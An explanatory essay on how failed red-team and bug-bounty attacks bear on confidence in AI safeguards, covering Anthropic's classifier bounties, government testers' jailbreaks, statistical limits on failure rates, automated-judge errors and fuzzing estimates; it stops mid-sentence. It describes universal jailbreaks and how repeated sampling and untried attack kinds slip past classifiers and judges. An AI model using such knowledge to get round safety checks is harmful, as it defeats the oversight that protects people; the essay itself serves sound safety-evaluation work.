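# How adversarial testing effort bears on confidence in AI safety measures

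## What a failed attack can and cannot show

Adversarial testing means attacking a system, usually at its owner's invitation, to learn whether its defences hold. Software companies have long tested their products this way, and AI developers now test their safety measures the same way. A safety measure is anything meant to stop an AI system from causing a given harm, such as training that teaches a model to refuse certain requests or a separate program that blocks them. An attack is a deliberate attempt to make the measure fail, and a break is an attack that succeeds by a standard fixed beforehand.

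Organised attacks of this kind are called red teaming. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online safety regulator, divides the work into four steps. The organisers pick a team and set its objectives, the team writes and tries attacks, someone analyses the outputs, and the company acts on the findings. Red teamers change their attacks as they learn, whereas a benchmark uses the same prompts for every model. A bug bounty opens the work to outsiders with a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a break.

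A failed attack is evidence that a safety measure works, but that evidence can be strong or almost worthless. The hours or attempts that a company reports are not enough to tell which.

### A classifier under attack

In January 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which tests a safety measure against weapons requests. The measure uses two classifiers (programs that sort text into categories). One checks what the user sends, and the other checks the language model's answer as it appears and cuts it off if it looks harmful. The team trained both on artificial examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

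Sharma and colleagues were most worried about a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a whole range of forbidden requests. A novice trying to make a weapon needs reliable answers to many questions, so a method that works on only one is of limited use. They therefore offered a bounty of up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of ten forbidden questions a method unlocked. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of an unprotected model's answer. About 183 people took an active part, and the researchers estimate that they spent 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). By the researchers' count, none of the 113 reports they received unlocked all ten questions.

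Nobody broke the prototype by that standard. Nine reports did get substantive answers to more than six of the ten questions, which would have counted as breaks under a majority rule. Sharma and colleagues reply that many answers scored highly because they were long or vaguely reworded the question, and would have helped a weapon-maker less than their scores suggest. When they required answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, no report succeeded on more than five questions. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, and it is easier to block attacks with a system that refuses so much.

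The following month, Anthropic put a classifier-guarded model online for a week and invited the public to attack it, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. The company's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours attacking the model and that none succeeded in the first five days. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a method that Anthropic judged universal. If the demo had ended on the fifth day, it would have been another test with no successful attack.

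### Three claims behind "nobody has broken it"

People cite failed attacks to support at least three different claims. The strongest is that no break exists. A more modest claim is that finding a break takes more than a stated amount of effort, such as a week of work by a skilled team. The third is that breaks are rarer than a stated rate under a stated kind of attack.

A single successful attack refutes the claim that no break exists, but failed attacks can seldom do much to establish it. Herley (2016) explains in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observation can show that a system is insecure but can't show that an arbitrary system is secure. Testing every prompt is infeasible because a model that reads text in fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^470 possible prompts just 100 fragments long.

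A proof that covers every attack at once could support the claim, but a proof is only as good as its assumptions. *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, describes how researchers proved that seL4, an operating-system core, lets information flow through storage only where the security policy permits. Five years later, researchers discovered Spectre, a leak in the processor itself that violated the proven property. Cryptographers mostly build on hardness assumptions, which are unproved claims that no feasible method solves a certain mathematical problem. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any AI model.

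Claims about how much effort an attack takes are easier to assess. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that by late 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had examined. The claim that no attack would succeed was therefore false for those systems. But in tests for biological misuse, one system took 10 minutes of expert time to break, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours.

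A successful break sets an upper limit on the effort an attack requires, since somebody managed it with that much. Failed searches suggest a lower limit, but only for attackers with similar skills and tools, so evidence about effort needs a record of who attacked, what they used and how long they spent. The effort required can also fall sharply later. The 10-minute break was so quick because the tester could use a weakness that was already public.

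The effort needed to break a safeguard also depends on what counts as a break. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company expected the classifiers that block hacking requests to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". Testers from the UK institute found a jailbreak within a few hours that worked for single questions in areas such as finding software vulnerabilities. About two days later, they could sometimes carry it through several steps of an automated task, but they could not reliably get the model to complete long tasks. This contradicts Anthropic's expectation if the single questions count as a break, but probably doesn't if only the long tasks count. The institute also warned against treating its hours as a measure of relative robustness, because it had to adapt its methods to a new setting in a short time. A draft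 scale that Anthropic published in July 2026 would make it easier to state what counts as a break. It grades a jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it.

A claim about how often attacks succeed requires a count of the attempts and a description of them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports both for several generations of Anthropic's classifiers. It counts a serious break when one attack gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Red teamers achieved 13 serious breaks in 695,000 queries against the older design and one in about 198,000 against the newest. Statistical methods can turn such counts into a limit on the failure rate, but the limit applies only to attempts like those counted.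 An attacker who finds a working method can reuse it, and their success rate may then be close to one. A low rate per attempt is therefore decent evidence that casual misuse will rarely succeed, but rather poor evidence that a determined person would fail if given a month.

### How far a failed search should move an opinion

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, makes this more exact. Let p be the probability, before testing, that the measure is sound, meaning free of the kind of flaw in question. Let d be the testing's detection power, the probability that it would have found such a flaw if there was one.

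A search can come up empty in two ways. The measure may be sound, which has probability p, and then there is nothing to find. Or the measure is flawed and the search misses the flaw, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − d). The probability of soundness after a failed search is the first of these as a share of the total:

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

If someone starts undecided, with p = 0.5, a search with detection power 0.2 that finds nothing raises their confidence only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.56. With detection power 0.9, their confidence rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 0.91.

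Hours, prize money and the number of attempts affect the formula's result only through d. If a thousand people replay the same published list of attacks, d may stay about the same as it was after the first person tried them.

Confidence after a failed search also depends on the starting probability. A failed search multiplies the odds of soundness by 1 / (1 − d), which is a factor of 10 when d is 0.9. Someone who gave the measure a 1% chance of being sound ends up at about 9%. Given how reliably the UK institute has broken the systems it tested, a low starting probability seems right for the claim that no universal jailbreak exists, and the claim remains unlikely even after a very good search fails. If "sound" instead means that no break takes less than 100 hours of expert work, the starting probability can reasonably be higher, and a search by several experts who each spend a few hundred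 hours has a fair chance of finding a faster break if there is one. The same failed search can therefore justify real confidence that a break would take at least 100 hours, while adding very little confidence that no break exists.

All of this presupposes a threat model, a description of whom the measure must stop, what they want, and what they have to work with. Microsoft's AI red team, which had tested more than 100 products by late 2024, builds its threat models from five parts: the system under attack, the actor, the actor's techniques, the weakness those techniques exploit, and the resulting impact (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*). In the Anthropic bounty, the actor was a non-expert who needs reliable, detailed answers to many questions. A failed search under that threat model is little evidence that the measure would stop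 a state weapons programme whose scientists need help with one step. The choice of which system to test matters just as much. One bounty report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending text for a moment after the classifier had flagged it. They left the report out of their tally, which is reasonable if the system under test is the classifier, but an attacker could still have exploited the fault.

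### What detection power depends on

The total amount of testing effort matters, but so does how it is divided among people. Spread over 183 active participants, 4,720 hours comes to about 26 hours each. In a later test by Cunningham and colleagues, one universal jailbreak defeated a redesigned classifier, and the person who found it reported spending 100 hours on it. A group averaging 26 hours per person could easily miss a flaw like that, even with a large total, though the average hides the few who work much longer.

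Skill and tools can matter more than hours. Bounty participants sent 569,000 queries to another version of the classifier without finding a universal jailbreak. Expert red teamers outside the bounty then found some, using automated tools and what Cunningham and colleagues call substantial effort, so the bounty had missed flaws that were already there. Such clear evidence of a large search failing is rare, and it is a good reason not to assume a high d from a large number of queries alone.

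A failed attack is stronger evidence that a safeguard works when the attackers had access and feedback, because both help attackers a great deal. The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Anthropic's classifiers with unprotected versions of the models to practise on, internal documentation, and a live view of the classifier's scores. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic credits this access with finding more sophisticated flaws and says that repeated rounds of testing turned up more complex ones than single evaluations did. In the public demo, participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic points out that a real weapon-maker would have to find that out in the laboratory.

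Participants' incentives also matter. The bounty on the prototype classifiers paid out as soon as an answer was half as detailed as an unprotected model's, so participants had little reason to push further. Sharma and colleagues concede that stronger rewards might have produced stronger attacks.

Coverage means the share of possible kinds of attack that the testers tried. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a Microsoft test of a model that accepts both images and text. The model usually refused illegal requests in text but often complied when they were in images. A team that had spent a year testing only text would have had excellent detection power for text attacks and none for the image weakness. The Anthropic bounty also had limited coverage, since it tested a chatbot with preset questions and did not test other uses.

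Finally, someone has to recognise a break and report it honestly. Ofcom warns that human reviewers, especially inexperienced ones, miss harmful outputs. Automatic graders also make mistakes. In the demo, the grader declined to grade about 1% of submissions, and a corrected rerun would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of them. That loss is small, but unreported breaks could be a bigger problem because outsiders can't distinguish them from failed attacks. An attacker may keep a break for private use, and a company that runs several tests may publish only the flattering ones.

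### When the search succeeds and the maker repairs the flaw

Testers often find a flaw and the company fixes it, which leaves the measure with one fewer flaw. The discovery is also evidence about the process used to design the measure, because that process let the flaw through.

Either effect can be larger. Suppose a design process leaves either one flaw or ten, with equal probability, so the expected number is 5.5. A weak search, with a 10% chance of finding each flaw, finds exactly one, and the maker repairs it. That outcome has probability 0.10 if there was one flaw and about 0.39 if there were ten, so the probability that there were ten rises to about 0.79. The expected number of flaws still in the system is 0.79 × 9, or about 7, which is more than before the test even though the repair succeeded. A search with a 90% chance of finding each flaw would support the opposite conclusion. It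 would almost never find just one flaw out of ten, so the one it found was very probably the only one.

The kind of repair also matters. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses that the government testers reported, but after one universal jailbreak it restructured the safeguard to address the whole class of flaws behind it. If the restructuring works, it removes flaws that nobody has found yet, which a patch for a single technique does only by luck. *Guarantees in Security*, a 2024 essay on the philosophy of security, applies to security claims the idea that claims improve by meeting counterexamples, which it takes from Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos, philosophers of science and mathematics. On that view, restructuring a safeguard after a successful attack would be normal.

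A narrower repair followed in June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, according to the company, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms on routine coding work. The company also judged the bypass minor because weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities. The 99% figure is good evidence about that technique, but evidence about unreported techniques has to come from new attacks on the repaired system.

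## From failed attempts to a limit on the failure rate

Suppose that testers make n attempts to break a safety measure and every one fails. If each attempt has the same probability θ of succeeding, and no attempt affects another, the probability of n straight failures is (1 − θ)^n. The higher θ is, the less likely such a run becomes, so a long run of failures is evidence against high values of θ. By convention, statisticians set the limit at the value that would produce the run only 5% of the time:

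(1 − θ)^n = 0.05

The exact solution is θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When n is large, this is close to −ln(0.05)/n, and because ln(0.05) is about −3, the limit is about 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when no one in a drug trial has a particular side effect. For 3,000 failed attempts, it gives a limit of 0.1% per attempt.

Statisticians call this a 95% upper limit. It means that if the true rate were above 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 attempts all failing would be less than 5%. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.1%. Calculating that probability would require a starting probability, as Bayes' rule did above.

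A rate of 0.1% also offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. An attacker with 10,000 tries at that rate can expect about ten successes, and the probability that all the tries fail is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005. To limit this attacker's chance of any success to 5%, the rate would have to be below about 1 in 195,000, and testers would need nearly 600,000 failed attempts to show that. For the same 5% limit, testers need almost 60 failed attempts for every try they expect an attacker to make. The true rate may be far below 0.1%, or even zero, but 3,000 attempts are too few to show it.

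The same reasoning works when testers do find breaks. One break raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Cunningham and colleagues recorded one serious break in about 198,000 queries against Anthropic's newest classifiers, which would give a limit of roughly 1 in 42,000 if the queries were independent.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, a paper on comparing interventions, warns that combining several of these limits gives a more pessimistic result than the stated 5% implies. If ten separate tests each consist of 3,000 failed attempts, each test has a limit of 0.1%, and the average of those limits is also 0.1%. But the 30,000 failed attempts pooled together support a limit of 0.01% on the average failure rate.

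### How much the prior matters

A Bayesian starts with a probability distribution for θ, called the prior, and updates it. The prior is usually a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and can take many shapes. It has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). The arithmetic is easy because n failures turn Beta(a, b) into Beta(a, b + n). The prior therefore acts roughly like having already seen a successes and b failures.

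The flat prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate as equally likely. After 3,000 failed attempts, it gives a 95% probability that θ is below 0.1%, which matches the rule of three. Beta(0.5, 0.5), another standard choice for people who claim no special knowledge, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1 and lowers the limit to 0.064%, or about 1 in 1,600. With Beta(0.01, 0.01), which puts nearly all its weight at the two extremes, the limit falls to about 1 in 900,000. Changing only the prior therefore changes the limit almost 900-fold. If the testers had seen 30 breaks in 3,000 attempts, all three priors would have given an average rate of about 1%.

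*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* concludes from such disagreements that analysts should put what they know into the prior. For a new version of Anthropic's classifiers, one could start from the older design's 13 serious breaks in 695,000 queries. That prior has an average rate of about 1 in 53,500, and 3,000 more failed attempts barely change it. The result then depends almost entirely on the assumption that the new classifiers and their attackers resemble the old ones. That assumption may be reasonable, but whoever reports the number should state it.

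According to the same paper, deliberately cautious limits can lead to bad decisions later. For instance, a company that ranks its safeguards by the upper limits on their failure rates may spend its money on the one it has tested least instead of a better-tested one with known breaks.

### When some targets are easier than others

So far θ has been a single number, but in practice a model may refuse one forbidden request almost every time and comply with another fairly often. The average rate is then a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can achieve.

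Call each forbidden request a target, and suppose that the targets' success probabilities follow a Beta(α, β) distribution. This is a different use of the Beta curve, since it now describes real variation among targets and not an analyst's uncertainty about one rate. A target with probability θ survives N tries with probability (1 − θ)^N. To get the share of all targets that survive, one averages this over the distribution:

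unbroken share = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

Here B(α, β) is the area under the curve θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1) between 0 and 1. Multiplying that curve by (1 − θ)^N raises its second exponent by N, which is why β + N appears in the numerator. The expected attack success rate within N tries is 1 minus the unbroken share. For large N, the unbroken share shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), so α determines how fast the success rate approaches 1 as N grows.

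The table compares three sets of targets. In each set, a single try succeeds 1% of the time on average. The table shows the share of targets that an attacker breaks within a given number of tries per target.

| Tries per target | All targets at 1% | Beta(1, 99) | Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 22% |
| 1,000 | about 100% | 91% | 37% |
| 10,000 | about 100% | 99% | 50% |

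For Beta(1, 99) the formula reduces to 99/(99 + N), so 99/1,099, or 9%, of the targets survive 1,000 tries. Ten times as many tries leave about a tenth as many survivors. With Beta(0.1, 9.9), ten times as many tries still leave 79% as many survivors, because the early tries break the weak targets and the rest are very hard to break. Just over half of all targets under Beta(0.1, 9.9) fail less than once in 10,000 tries.

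The 1% average can therefore mislead in either direction. Someone who applied it to every target would expect 1,000 tries to break nearly all of them, when the true figure might be 37%. But about 2.4% of the targets in that set give way on more than one try in ten, and an attacker who wants one of those would need fewer than ten tries on average. Testing that finds no breaks has a similar weakness, since 3,000 failed attempts spread evenly over 100 requests leave an upper limit of nearly 10% on the success rate for any one request.

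### Predicting many tries from a few

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this curve can predict the results of many attack attempts from a few. They used 159 harmful requests and 12 combinations of model (Llama-3.1-8B or GPT-4.1-mini), automated attack (three types) and automated judge (two). For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request, so they knew the true results. They then drew 100 attempts per request, fitted α and β to those, and predicted the share of requests for which an attack would succeed within 1,000 attempts.

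Their best method predicts the share of requests still unbroken after N tries by multiplying the share unbroken after n tries by (n/N)^α. For example, if 60% survive 100 tries and α is 0.3, the predicted share surviving 1,000 tries is 60% × 0.1^0.3, or about 30%. On average, the predictions missed the true success rate by 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as exact, missed by 12.04 points. Its flaw is that it assigns a rate of zero to a request with no breaks in 100 tries, and so predicts that the request will never break.

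The fitted curves also explain why comparing attacks on a single try can misidentify the more dangerous one. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with one of the judges, a trained attack generator had a first-try success rate of about 27%, according to the fitted curves, compared with 15% for random changes to the letters of the request. But the random changes had the higher α, and after 1,000 tries they had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the generator.

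This is good evidence that extrapolation can work, but only over a modest distance and for models that break fairly easily. The predictions reached ten times beyond the data, and even the least successful combination broke 72% of requests within 1,000 tries. The Beta distribution fitted acceptably in nine of the 12 combinations. Feng and colleagues suggest that it failed in the other three because too many requests were near 0% or 100%. The predictions were too low in nine combinations, by up to six points, so the remaining error tends to make models look safer than they are.

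The method gives no useful estimate when testers see no breaks, which is the case that matters for a well-defended system. The best-fitting α then shrinks to zero, and the curve predicts no breaks at any budget.

### Forecasting breaks that nobody has seen

One way round this is to measure how close each attempt came to succeeding. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, so researchers with access to those probabilities can calculate how likely a particular harmful answer was, even if the model never gave it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour that query's elicitation probability. They forecast the highest elicitation probability among many more queries than they tested.

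They rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The steps are fairly simple:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Among the highest scores, the theory suggests that ln S(ψ) falls roughly in a straight line, aψ + b.
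3. Fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in N would exceed, and convert it back into a probability.

Jones and colleagues tried this on queries about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so a single forecast could be badly wrong.

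Underestimating a risk is usually more dangerous than overestimating it. The method underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way of scoring such estimates that lets evaluators penalise underestimates more heavily and gives a finite score even when a method's estimate is exactly zero.

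Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact sentence, although a model could give the same information in many other words. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the probability of any harmful answer. It does this by sampling from a deliberately less safe version of the model and correcting for the difference. If that version is 1,000 times as likely as the real model to give a certain harmful answer, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of a harmful answer. This method, importance sampling, needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the real model repeatedly. It can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 failed attempts to get a harmful answer from the real model would only support an upper limit of 0.6%.

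However, this method requires the model's internal weights, which outside testers seldom have. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that samples only from the original model and keeps shifting effort to the partial answers that look most likely to end badly. It still uses the model's internal signals to choose these answers. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead gives the model extra training, which makes Jones and colleagues' forecasts of its worst failures more accurate.

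Angell and colleagues also measured how often repeated sampling finds harmful answers that testing one answer per request would miss. They put 313 harmful requests to five models without a jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one that the judge classified as harmful. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The reliability of the higher figures depends on the judge's accuracy.

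### Errors by automated judges

Nobody can read millions of answers, so researchers usually use an automated judge, normally a language model or a smaller classifier, to identify breaks. The judge can miss real breaks, which lowers the measured failure rate, or raise false alarms, which increases it.

The limit of 3/n is too low if the judge misses breaks. If it misses a share m of them, an attempt leads to a recorded break with probability θ(1 − m), and the limit on θ rises to 3/(n(1 − m)). In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four judges on 100 answers, half of them harmful. The judges missed 2%, 4%, 12% and 50% of the harmful ones. With the judge that missed 50%, 3,000 recorded failures would support a limit of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. The judge that missed 12% missed 36% when the researchers had the same answers rewritten as stories. Feng and colleagues used that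 judge as one of their two. These percentages are rough because they come from only 50 harmful answers, but they show that a judge's error rate on ordinary text may not hold for the unusual text that attacks tend to produce.

False alarms make a system look weaker than it is. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges with human labels on two sets of answers. The best judge wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed attacks in one set and 3.9% in the other. The second set contained no outright refusals, so all its answers were fairly hard to classify. At 3.9%, a judge would raise about 117 false alarms in 3,000 such answers if none were real breaks.

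*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. After attacks on four models, people checked 6,642 answers that one judge had flagged as harmful and, by the paper's counts, agreed about only 1,437 (22%). On a balanced sample of these answers, four other judges did little better than chance. These results are compatible with Mu's figures, because the sample included only answers that one judge had already flagged, which leaves out the easy cases. They suggest that judges do badly on the answers that decide whether a system counts as broken.

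False alarms matter more with repeated sampling, because a single alarm in thousands of tries is enough to count a request as broken. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a request that gets 10,000 harmless answers has a 63% chance of being counted as broken. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that relies on heavy sampling went from the highest success rate to the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms. Angell and colleagues used the same judge that had flagged those 6,642 answers, with an equivalent cut-off. Their 74% is therefore probably too high, perhaps by a lot, though requests with many flagged answers are less doubtful than those with one or two.

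Having people check the answers that the judge flags removes false alarms, but it leaves missed breaks in the data because nobody looks at the answers the judge passed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* has this gap too, since its labellers saw only flagged answers. When a test finds no breaks after human review, the review may have removed harmless false alarms while leaving dangerous misses undetected. Checking a random sample of the unflagged answers would help, although a small sample could easily fail to include a rare miss.

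Judges can also be inconsistent, because many give verdicts that are partly random, so the same answer may pass once and fail the next time. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) ran four attacks on five models and counted an attack as successful only if the judge returned a harmful verdict ten times in a row. Success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single verdict. When they turned off the judge's randomness, the drop disappeared. With the randomness turned up, one attack's success rate under the ten-verdict rule fell from 86% to 32%. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because the study used only ten requests and one changed result moves a rate by ten points.

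Requiring ten agreeing verdicts makes sense for comparing attacks, but it's a poor basis for a safety limit because it can miss real breaks. A judge that recognises a certain real break 95% of the time would do so ten times in a row only about 60% of the time. An attacker needs just one useful answer, however consistently a judge would flag it.

### Repeated attacks and missing attacks

The 3/n rule also counts every attempt as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose that 3,000 attempts consist of 30 ideas with 100 small variations on each. If the variations on an idea always succeed or fail together, the testers have in effect run only 30 trials. The limit is then about 10%, and it applies to ideas rather than prompts. In most testing, the effective number of trials probably lies between the number of ideas and the number of prompts, but readers can't work out where from a report that gives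 only the number of prompts. The 3/n limit is too optimistic when attempts resemble one another, and also when testers never revise their attacks but real attackers will.

The kinds of attack that testers never try can matter even more. Let w be the share of real attacks that belong to such kinds. The failed tests limit the success rate of the other attacks to 3/n, but the untried ones could succeed every time, so the limit on the overall rate becomes

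(1 − w) × 3/n + w

If w is 1%, then 3,000 failed attempts support a limit of about 1.1% on the failure rate. Three million failed attempts lower the limit only to about 1.0%, because more attempts of the same kinds don't reduce w.

Even small differences between test prompts and real ones can matter. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording. Testers who used only the original wording would very likely have seen no harmful answer in 100,000 attempts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem for a different failure, excessive use of computing resources. Across 12 models, the estimated probabilities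 varied substantially with the distribution of prompts.

Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt. They suggest building test sets from past usage or a small trial release. That should work reasonably well for harm that ordinary users run into by accident, since their questions next month will probably resemble this month's. But deliberate attackers can switch to a method that doesn't appear in past traffic, so there is no reliable way to estimate w from that traffic.

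## How software testing estimates the flaws not yet found

The record of a test gives some evidence of how much the test has missed. If new kinds of failure were still turning up in the last hour of testing, there are probably more to find. Software engineers have used this idea to produce numerical estimates, mostly for fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes.

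Some fuzzers build each input from scratch, while others make random changes to existing inputs. The most popular ones also record which parts of the program each input runs. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and varies it further. Böhme and Falk report in *Fuzzing* (2020) that Google had run fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines since 2016 and had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects.

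A fuzzer can run forever, so testers must decide when to stop it. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues) describes one possible rule, which is to stop when the fuzzer reaches fewer than, say, ten new branches of the code in 15 minutes. That rule saves machine time, but it can't be used to estimate the probability that the next input will expose a flaw.

### Counting the kinds of failure that appeared once

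The usual estimate of the chance that the next test shows a new kind of failure is f1/n, where n is the number of tests run so far and f1 is the number of kinds of failure that have appeared exactly once. According to the statistician I. J. Good, whose recollection *STADS* (2018) cites, Alan Turing developed this estimate during his wartime work on the German Enigma cipher.

The reason is that a test's result would have been new to someone who had seen all the other tests only if it showed a kind of failure that appeared just once in the record. This is true of f1 of the n tests, so the next test should have about an f1/n chance of showing a new kind of failure.

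Suppose that 10,000 tests produce 40 kinds of failure, 12 of which appeared once. The estimate is 12/10,000, or 0.12%, and doesn't depend on the other 28 kinds. It is rough, because chance alone could easily move the count of 12 by three or four in either direction.

The estimate also doesn't show how many kinds of flaw remain. A 0.12% chance that the next test reveals an unseen kind could come from 12 kinds that each turn up once in 10,000 tests, or from 1,200 that each turn up once in a million. In the first case, another 10,000 tests would probably find about eight kinds and leave four. In the second, they would find about 12 and leave nearly 1,190. A tester would see similar results from both programs during those 10,000 tests, even though the second would have far more kinds of flaw left.

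### When no test has failed

If no test has failed, f1 is zero and so is the estimate, which makes it uninformative. Marcel Böhme, a computer scientist who works on fuzzing, avoided this problem in *STADS* by borrowing from ecology. Biologists who keep catching species they haven't caught before can infer that the forest holds more, and a tester whose fuzzer keeps reaching new code can infer that there is more to reach. Böhme treats each branch of the code, or any other piece of program behaviour, as a species, and each input as a sample that may contain several species.

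Testers call the chance that the next input exposes a flaw the residual risk. Because a first failure would also count as a new species, this risk can be no higher than the chance that the next input shows any new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) concludes that the Good-Turing estimate gives an upper limit on the residual risk even when a testing campaign has found no errors.

For example, if 10 million inputs cause no failure and 50 branches were each reached by only one input, the Good-Turing estimate is five in a million. The rule of three gives a much lower limit, 0.3 in a million, if the inputs are independent draws from one fixed source. Good-Turing is still useful because it shows whether the inputs are reaching new behaviour. The rule of three gives the same limit for two fuzzers that each ran 10 million inputs without a failure, even if one stopped reaching new code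 in the first minute.

*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) shows that the estimate can also be far too high. In its example, four pieces of code have each appeared exactly once after 99 runs, which gives an estimate of 0.04. The 100th run then takes a rarely used path and touches about a thousand new pieces. The estimate jumps to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one piece seen only once. Three of the 100 runs do, so the estimate becomes 0.03. On eight real programs, the median error was a fifth of the older method's. Overestimates are fairly harmless for safety, but they lead testers to keep running a fuzzer long after they could have stopped.

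Underestimating the remaining risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, and it can happen when the tester learns during the campaign. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this problem adaptive bias, in which the probability of finding a particular error rises as testing continues. Suppose that a flaw lies behind two checks and that one random input in 10,000 passes each. A fuzzer that generates every input from scratch would hit the flaw once in 100 million inputs. But a fuzzer that keeps the first input to pass the first check can make variations on it. If half of those still pass the first check, each variation has a one in 20,000 chance of hitting the flaw, which is 5,000 times higher than before.

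Böhme and colleagues propose new estimators for this problem, but it is still being researched. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) examines the idea that the bias is smallest when the number of species seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. Such ideas are hard to check because nobody knows how much of a real program a fuzzer could eventually reach.

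A red team testing an AI model could use the same count by sorting its successful attacks into kinds. Adaptive bias would be severe, since a tester who notices a half-working jailbreak will try to improve it. The choice of kinds would matter even more. If an analyst grouped the 12 single failures in the earlier example into three kinds that appeared four times each, f1 and the estimate would both fall to zero. If the analyst instead counted every forbidden topic as its own kind, one universal jailbreak could add dozens of kinds at once, much like the long path in Lee and Böhme's illustration. A red team that wants a meaningful estimate should therefore fix its categories before it sees the results.

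### The cost of the next flaw

The Good-Turing estimate concerns the next test. A developer also needs to know how much an attacker could find with far more tests. Böhme and Falk studied this by running two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. Most campaigns ran for six hours, and they repeated each one between four and 20 times. One set of 25 programs contained known vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use), so they could record when the fuzzer found each vulnerability.

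They simulated the extra machines by rescaling the clock, so that a discovery after 60 minutes on one machine counted as a discovery after 30 minutes on two. This assumes that the machines share their progress instantly and without overhead, so real machines would do somewhat worse.

Using 512 machines instead of one cut the time needed to find the same vulnerabilities from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute. Finding additional vulnerabilities in the same time was much harder, because each doubling of the machines added only about as many as the doubling before. For some programs, extra machines helped even less. On Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

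The explanation starts from the probability p_i that a random input triggers flaw i. After n inputs, the expected number of flaws found is

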